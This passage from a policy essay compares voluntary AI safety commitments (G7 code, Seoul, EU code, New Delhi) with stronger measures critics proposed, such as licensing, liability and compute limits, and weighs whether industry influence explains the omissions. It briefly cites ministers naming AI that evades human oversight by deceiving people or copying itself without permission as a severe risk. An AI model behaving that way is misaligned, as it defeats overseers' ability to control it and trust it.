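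The New Delhi commitments cover studies of how people use AI models and testing in different languages. Neither subject is central to the Seoul text, so the commitments widen the range of what companies have promised governments. But a company that already published such studies, or already tested its models in Hindi or Swahili, could sign without changing its plans. Telling whether the promises had any effect would require comparing what each company published and which languages it tested before February 2026 with what it did a year or two later.

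The wording of the New Delhi commitments will make that comparison difficult. "Strengthening" an existing test could mean any improvement, however small, and signatories can choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The Seoul promise was easier to check because it named a document and a deadline. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve performance in Indian languages, since it would help them sell to a huge market. Anthropic announced at the summit that India had become its second-largest market. If its models improve in those languages, its commercial interests would explain the change at least as well as its promise.

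The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that participants had discussed risks such as child safety and loss of control more urgently than ever in the corridors, but that none of these risks were included in the official outcome.

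## What did the texts leave out?

Brakel complained that the official outcome in New Delhi left out risks the participants thought urgent. The three earlier texts also have gaps. Politicians, researchers and the head of one leading company had publicly proposed stronger measures, such as licences for the most powerful models and a right to sue when AI causes harm. The texts include weaker versions of some of these measures and omit others entirely.

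### Power over the agenda

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which options people consider. A company with this power never has to argue against licensing, because nobody proposes it. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power has two faces, and that their colleagues saw only the one visible in open disputes. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called the hidden face "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

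They also warned against judging power by who gets their way. If a president sends Congress only the bills he expects most members to like, Congress may pass them all, but this doesn't show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, sixteen companies accepted the whole Seoul text, but the governments may have been persuasive or may have asked only for what the companies would accept. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, suggested that the vagueness of the White House pledge could reflect what the companies were willing to agree to.

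Such power is very hard to prove, because an option that nobody raised leaves no vote, draft or minutes. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that nobody had done empirical research on nondecisions, including Bachrach and Baratz, who introduced the idea. He thought much of the necessary data was unobtainable. Bachrach and Baratz expected little from interviews, since some participants would be unaware of what had happened and others would want to hide it. Wolfinger also complained that the pair later stretched the term so far that any win by a decision-maker seemed to count as a nondecision.

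*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) also objects that the concept confuses covert control with a general bias in the system. A company might have privately talked officials out of licensing, or everyone involved might have assumed from the start that developers should manage their own risks, so no persuasion was needed. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, describes a likely source of that assumption. Private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, so officials who want to influence those decisions have to start from what the firms already do.

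One partial solution is to check whether the texts include measures that people proposed publicly. This cannot reveal ideas that nobody raised, and an omission alone does not show who was responsible for it.

### Seven proposals

In May 2023, the same week G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license AI models above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing law that would also let people sue AI companies over certain harms.

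In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people to win compensation in court. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a requirement that developers publish a summary of the copyrighted material they use in training.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, went much further on the eve of the Bletchley summit. He wanted governments to limit computing power and AI capabilities, monitor chips and halt the development of better ones. He also proposed that panels of independent actuaries estimate the danger from each company. G7 leaders had published their code a day before he wrote, so they cannot have rejected his version of these ideas.

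| Measure | Proposed by | G7 code | Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training or release | Altman, May 2023; Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | None | None; the company decides | No licence, but a safety report to the AI Office |
| Mandatory independent risk assessment | Soares, October 2023 | Voluntary "independent external testing" | Outside evaluations considered "as appropriate" | Required for models with systemic risk, with exemptions |
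| Thresholds set by governments | Soares, October 2023; ministers at Seoul, May 2024 | None | Companies set them, with government input "as appropriate" | Signatories define their own risk tiers |
| Liability | European Commission, September 2022 | None | None | None; the AI Act allows fines |
| Limits on computing power | Soares, October 2023 | None | None | None; the Act uses computing power to decide which models have extra duties |
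| Public disclosure of training data | European Parliament, June 2023 | Traceable datasets; transparency as an option | None | Left to the Act, which requires a public summary |
| Remedies for people harmed | Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Only a reference to UN and OECD standards | None | Complaints by copyright holders to the provider |

The accountability test Rost uses helps to explain the pattern. It requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences if the justification fails. Most of the proposals that survived in a weaker form help outsiders see what companies do, through testing, documentation and reports. Licensing, liability and limits on computing power would have let outsiders refuse a company permission or make it pay, but none of them reached the G7 or Seoul texts. The EU code has some of this force because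 the AI Act provides for fines, but the money does not go to people harmed.

Independent assessment came closest to full adoption, though the EU version is narrower than what Soares had in mind. Under the code, evaluators test a particular model for systemic risks, whereas his actuaries would have judged whether a company should be operating at all. He also suggested that companies might pay something like an insurance premium to the people they put at risk.

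The G7 code calls on developers to "seek to enable traceability" of their training datasets in support of testing. That would help testers find where a dangerous ability came from, but this provision does not require developers to tell the public anything. The code's final action lists transparency only as an example of what a company "could" do about data.

The weak provisions on remedy are even easier to miss. The G7 code says companies should act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to help put right the harm they cause. At Seoul, ministers encouraged everyone involved in AI to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts" (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The companies' own commitments, announced the day before, have no such clause. Neither the G7 code nor the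 Seoul commitments give an injured person a new way to complain or claim compensation.

### The thresholds governments said they would develop

On 21 May 2024 the companies at Seoul promised to set their own risk thresholds. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds too. In the UK Government press release, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would set levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

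The difference is smaller in the two texts than she made it sound. Both kinds of threshold concern the risk from a model without adequate safeguards. Governments were to identify when that risk becomes severe, and companies would decide when a severe risk becomes intolerable. A common definition of "severe" would have let outsiders check whether all the companies were starting from the same level of risk.

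Ministers made some progress at the summit itself. They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks:

- helping non-state actors to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.

The ministers also listed factors to consider when assessing a model, including its safeguards, how widely people use it and how they might misuse it. But they set no threshold for any of these. A model had to "meaningfully assist" someone seeking a weapon, for example, but the ministers did not define how much help was meaningful.

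The promise was also weaker than the press release, which announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement, ministers only "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They never describe the thresholds as shared, and they do not commit to agreeing on any.

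No such proposals appear to have come out by the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's closing declaration set no thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it, though both had signed the Seoul statement. By then ministers had received the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety, which they had also asked for. Most of the sixteen companies had published a safety framework by about the same date, but the governments had not given them a common standard.

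Governments do not appear to have published shared thresholds since then either. According to Brakel, the official outcome at New Delhi a year later did not cover loss of control, one of the two dangers that ministers had singled out at Seoul. The EU has gone furthest with the AI Act's computing threshold, but it uses that figure only to determine which providers have extra duties, not to set how much danger is acceptable.

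The missing thresholds also weakened the companies' promises. The Seoul commitments tie companies' thresholds to international agreements, and a formal agreement on AI thresholds could have made that clause more specific. Without one, companies have to look to older treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but does not specify how much help an AI model may give to someone trying to make one.

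There is no public evidence that companies blocked the work. Politics is at least as good an explanation, since a new American administration that was wary of regulation had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. The work was also difficult, and ministers had admitted at Seoul that they needed more evidence about some of the risks.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Critics disagreed about which omissions mattered most. In October 2023 Soares, who was concerned with catastrophe, looked at the nine areas that the British government had asked companies to cover in their safety policies. He thought most of the requests were reasonable, but was struck that they left out independent risk assessment. He found none of the companies' replies close to adequate, though he thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's were better than the rest.

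Soares objected mainly to the default in safety frameworks, which let a company continue until a test shows that it should stop. He would have preferred companies to hold back unless they had a strong reason to continue. The Seoul commitments, agreed seven months later, kept the default he objected to.

He also asked what governments would do if the leading companies stopped while smaller groups were close behind. None of the three texts contains a plan for that. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model applies to each company separately, so if one company held back, another could still build the same thing.

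Matthew Gray, who read the companies' replies more closely than Soares, doubted that anyone could judge a company by its written policy. One company might pay up to $15,000 for finding a flaw and another up to $20,000, but a reader would learn very little from the difference. He thought the companies' track records mattered more, which was a reason to want independent assessors.

Soares started from the view, which few governments share, that any further progress with present methods towards AI smarter than humans is unacceptably dangerous. By that standard, only a text that halted development would have been adequate. But his case for outside assessment doesn't depend on that view, since someone who thinks the danger is small could also want outsiders to check a company's estimate of it.

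Bender, by contrast, told Tech Brew that the White House pledge's attention to models that copy themselves did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". Her criticism fits the Seoul commitments better than the G7 code, because the new promises made at Seoul concern only severe risks, while the code lists bias, privacy and disinformation alongside self-copying models.

Rights groups made a more detailed complaint about the EU code, whose third draft made it optional for providers to assess discrimination and other harms. In a joint letter to Virkkunen, 5Rights Foundation and others argued that this would affect other parts of the code too. They said outside evaluators would examine only the risks a provider had chosen to assess, and firms building products on its model might learn nothing about the others.

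The letter also contains some of the best evidence of agenda-setting in the EU process. According to the signatories, the chairs had defended their approach as one that "many companies are already using", which would make it easier to comply with the Act. The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the signatories described the chairs' reasoning fairly, companies' decisions years earlier about what their own policies would cover narrowed the code, regardless of any lobbying over the draft.

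The two groups of critics overlapped. The Future Society signed the letter and also campaigned against a general weakening of the code. The European Writers' Council, which represents creators, signed the letter too. None of the three texts requires developers to pay the people whose work they use in training, and the EU drafters had already weakened the checks on copyright in third-party datasets.

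Workers get even less attention. The G7 code mentions them once, as people who should receive training so they can benefit from AI. The ministers' statement from Seoul likewise discusses helping the workforce gain new skills. Neither text deals with job losses, the use of AI to monitor staff or workers' right to a say in how employers introduce it.

### Did company pressure cause the omissions?

The case for company influence is strongest where a text omitted a measure that officials had already proposed. The British guide of October 2023 recommended external verification and reports to the authorities. The Seoul commitments included neither, so someone had decided against known options, though not necessarily at a company's request.

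Companies also tried to influence the law behind the EU code. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described efforts to raise the AI Act's computing threshold, so that the Act would cover fewer models, and to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models. But Zeerak Talat, who wrote *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* with Birhane and colleagues, said in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma* that the team "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

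Licensing is the hardest omission to blame on the industry. Altman had asked for it, and Wei and colleagues note that in the classic theory of capture, established firms support licensing because it keeps newcomers out. Including a licensing scheme might therefore have drawn the same accusation of industry influence as leaving it out. Other companies had reason to oppose licensing, so its absence may have pleased some firms and disappointed others.

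Governments may have held back because they feared losing investment. The Seoul ministers gave innovation its own chapter alongside safety, and promised to support an environment "conducive to AI-driven innovation". That fits this explanation, but ministers say similar things about most new technologies, and none appears to have cited the fear as a reason for dropping a particular measure. The explanation is also hard to separate from company influence. If officials dropped a proposal because they expected companies to move elsewhere, the companies' power affected the text even if no company made a threat. Bachrach and Baratz's case of the president and Congress is an example of the same problem.

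The need for agreement among governments explains much of what is missing from the G7 code. Licensing and liability need legislation, and seven countries could hardly have designed common laws in five months, so the code lets jurisdictions implement its actions in their own ways. The American government also faced a divided Congress, which Bender thought might have left the White House feeling "stymied". These difficulties do not explain the weak clause on training data. The governments used the voluntary code to ask developers to publish reports on their models' limitations, and could also have asked them to describe their data.

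The limits of the AI Act explain several of the EU code's omissions better than lobbying does. The drafters could not use the code to introduce licences, a cap on computing power or a right to compensation, because the Act contains none of these. A separate Commission proposal also covered liability until February 2025, when the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

The argument from the Act is weaker for discrimination, because people disagreed about what the Act allowed. According to the 5Rights Foundation letter, representatives of the Parliament and the Spanish presidency, who had negotiated the Act, rejected the chairs' narrow reading of systemic risk. Where the Act clearly ruled a measure out, the argument doesn't explain why lawmakers had left that measure out of the Act.

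Immature science was a good reason for caution about thresholds, since nobody could say precisely how much help from a model would make a biological attack more likely. But governments could still have published provisional thresholds, as the companies did under the same uncertainty, and revised them as the evidence improved. Scientific uncertainty is also a poor reason for omitting liability or remedies, because courts can award compensation for harm that has already happened without agreement on how to test a model for future dangers.
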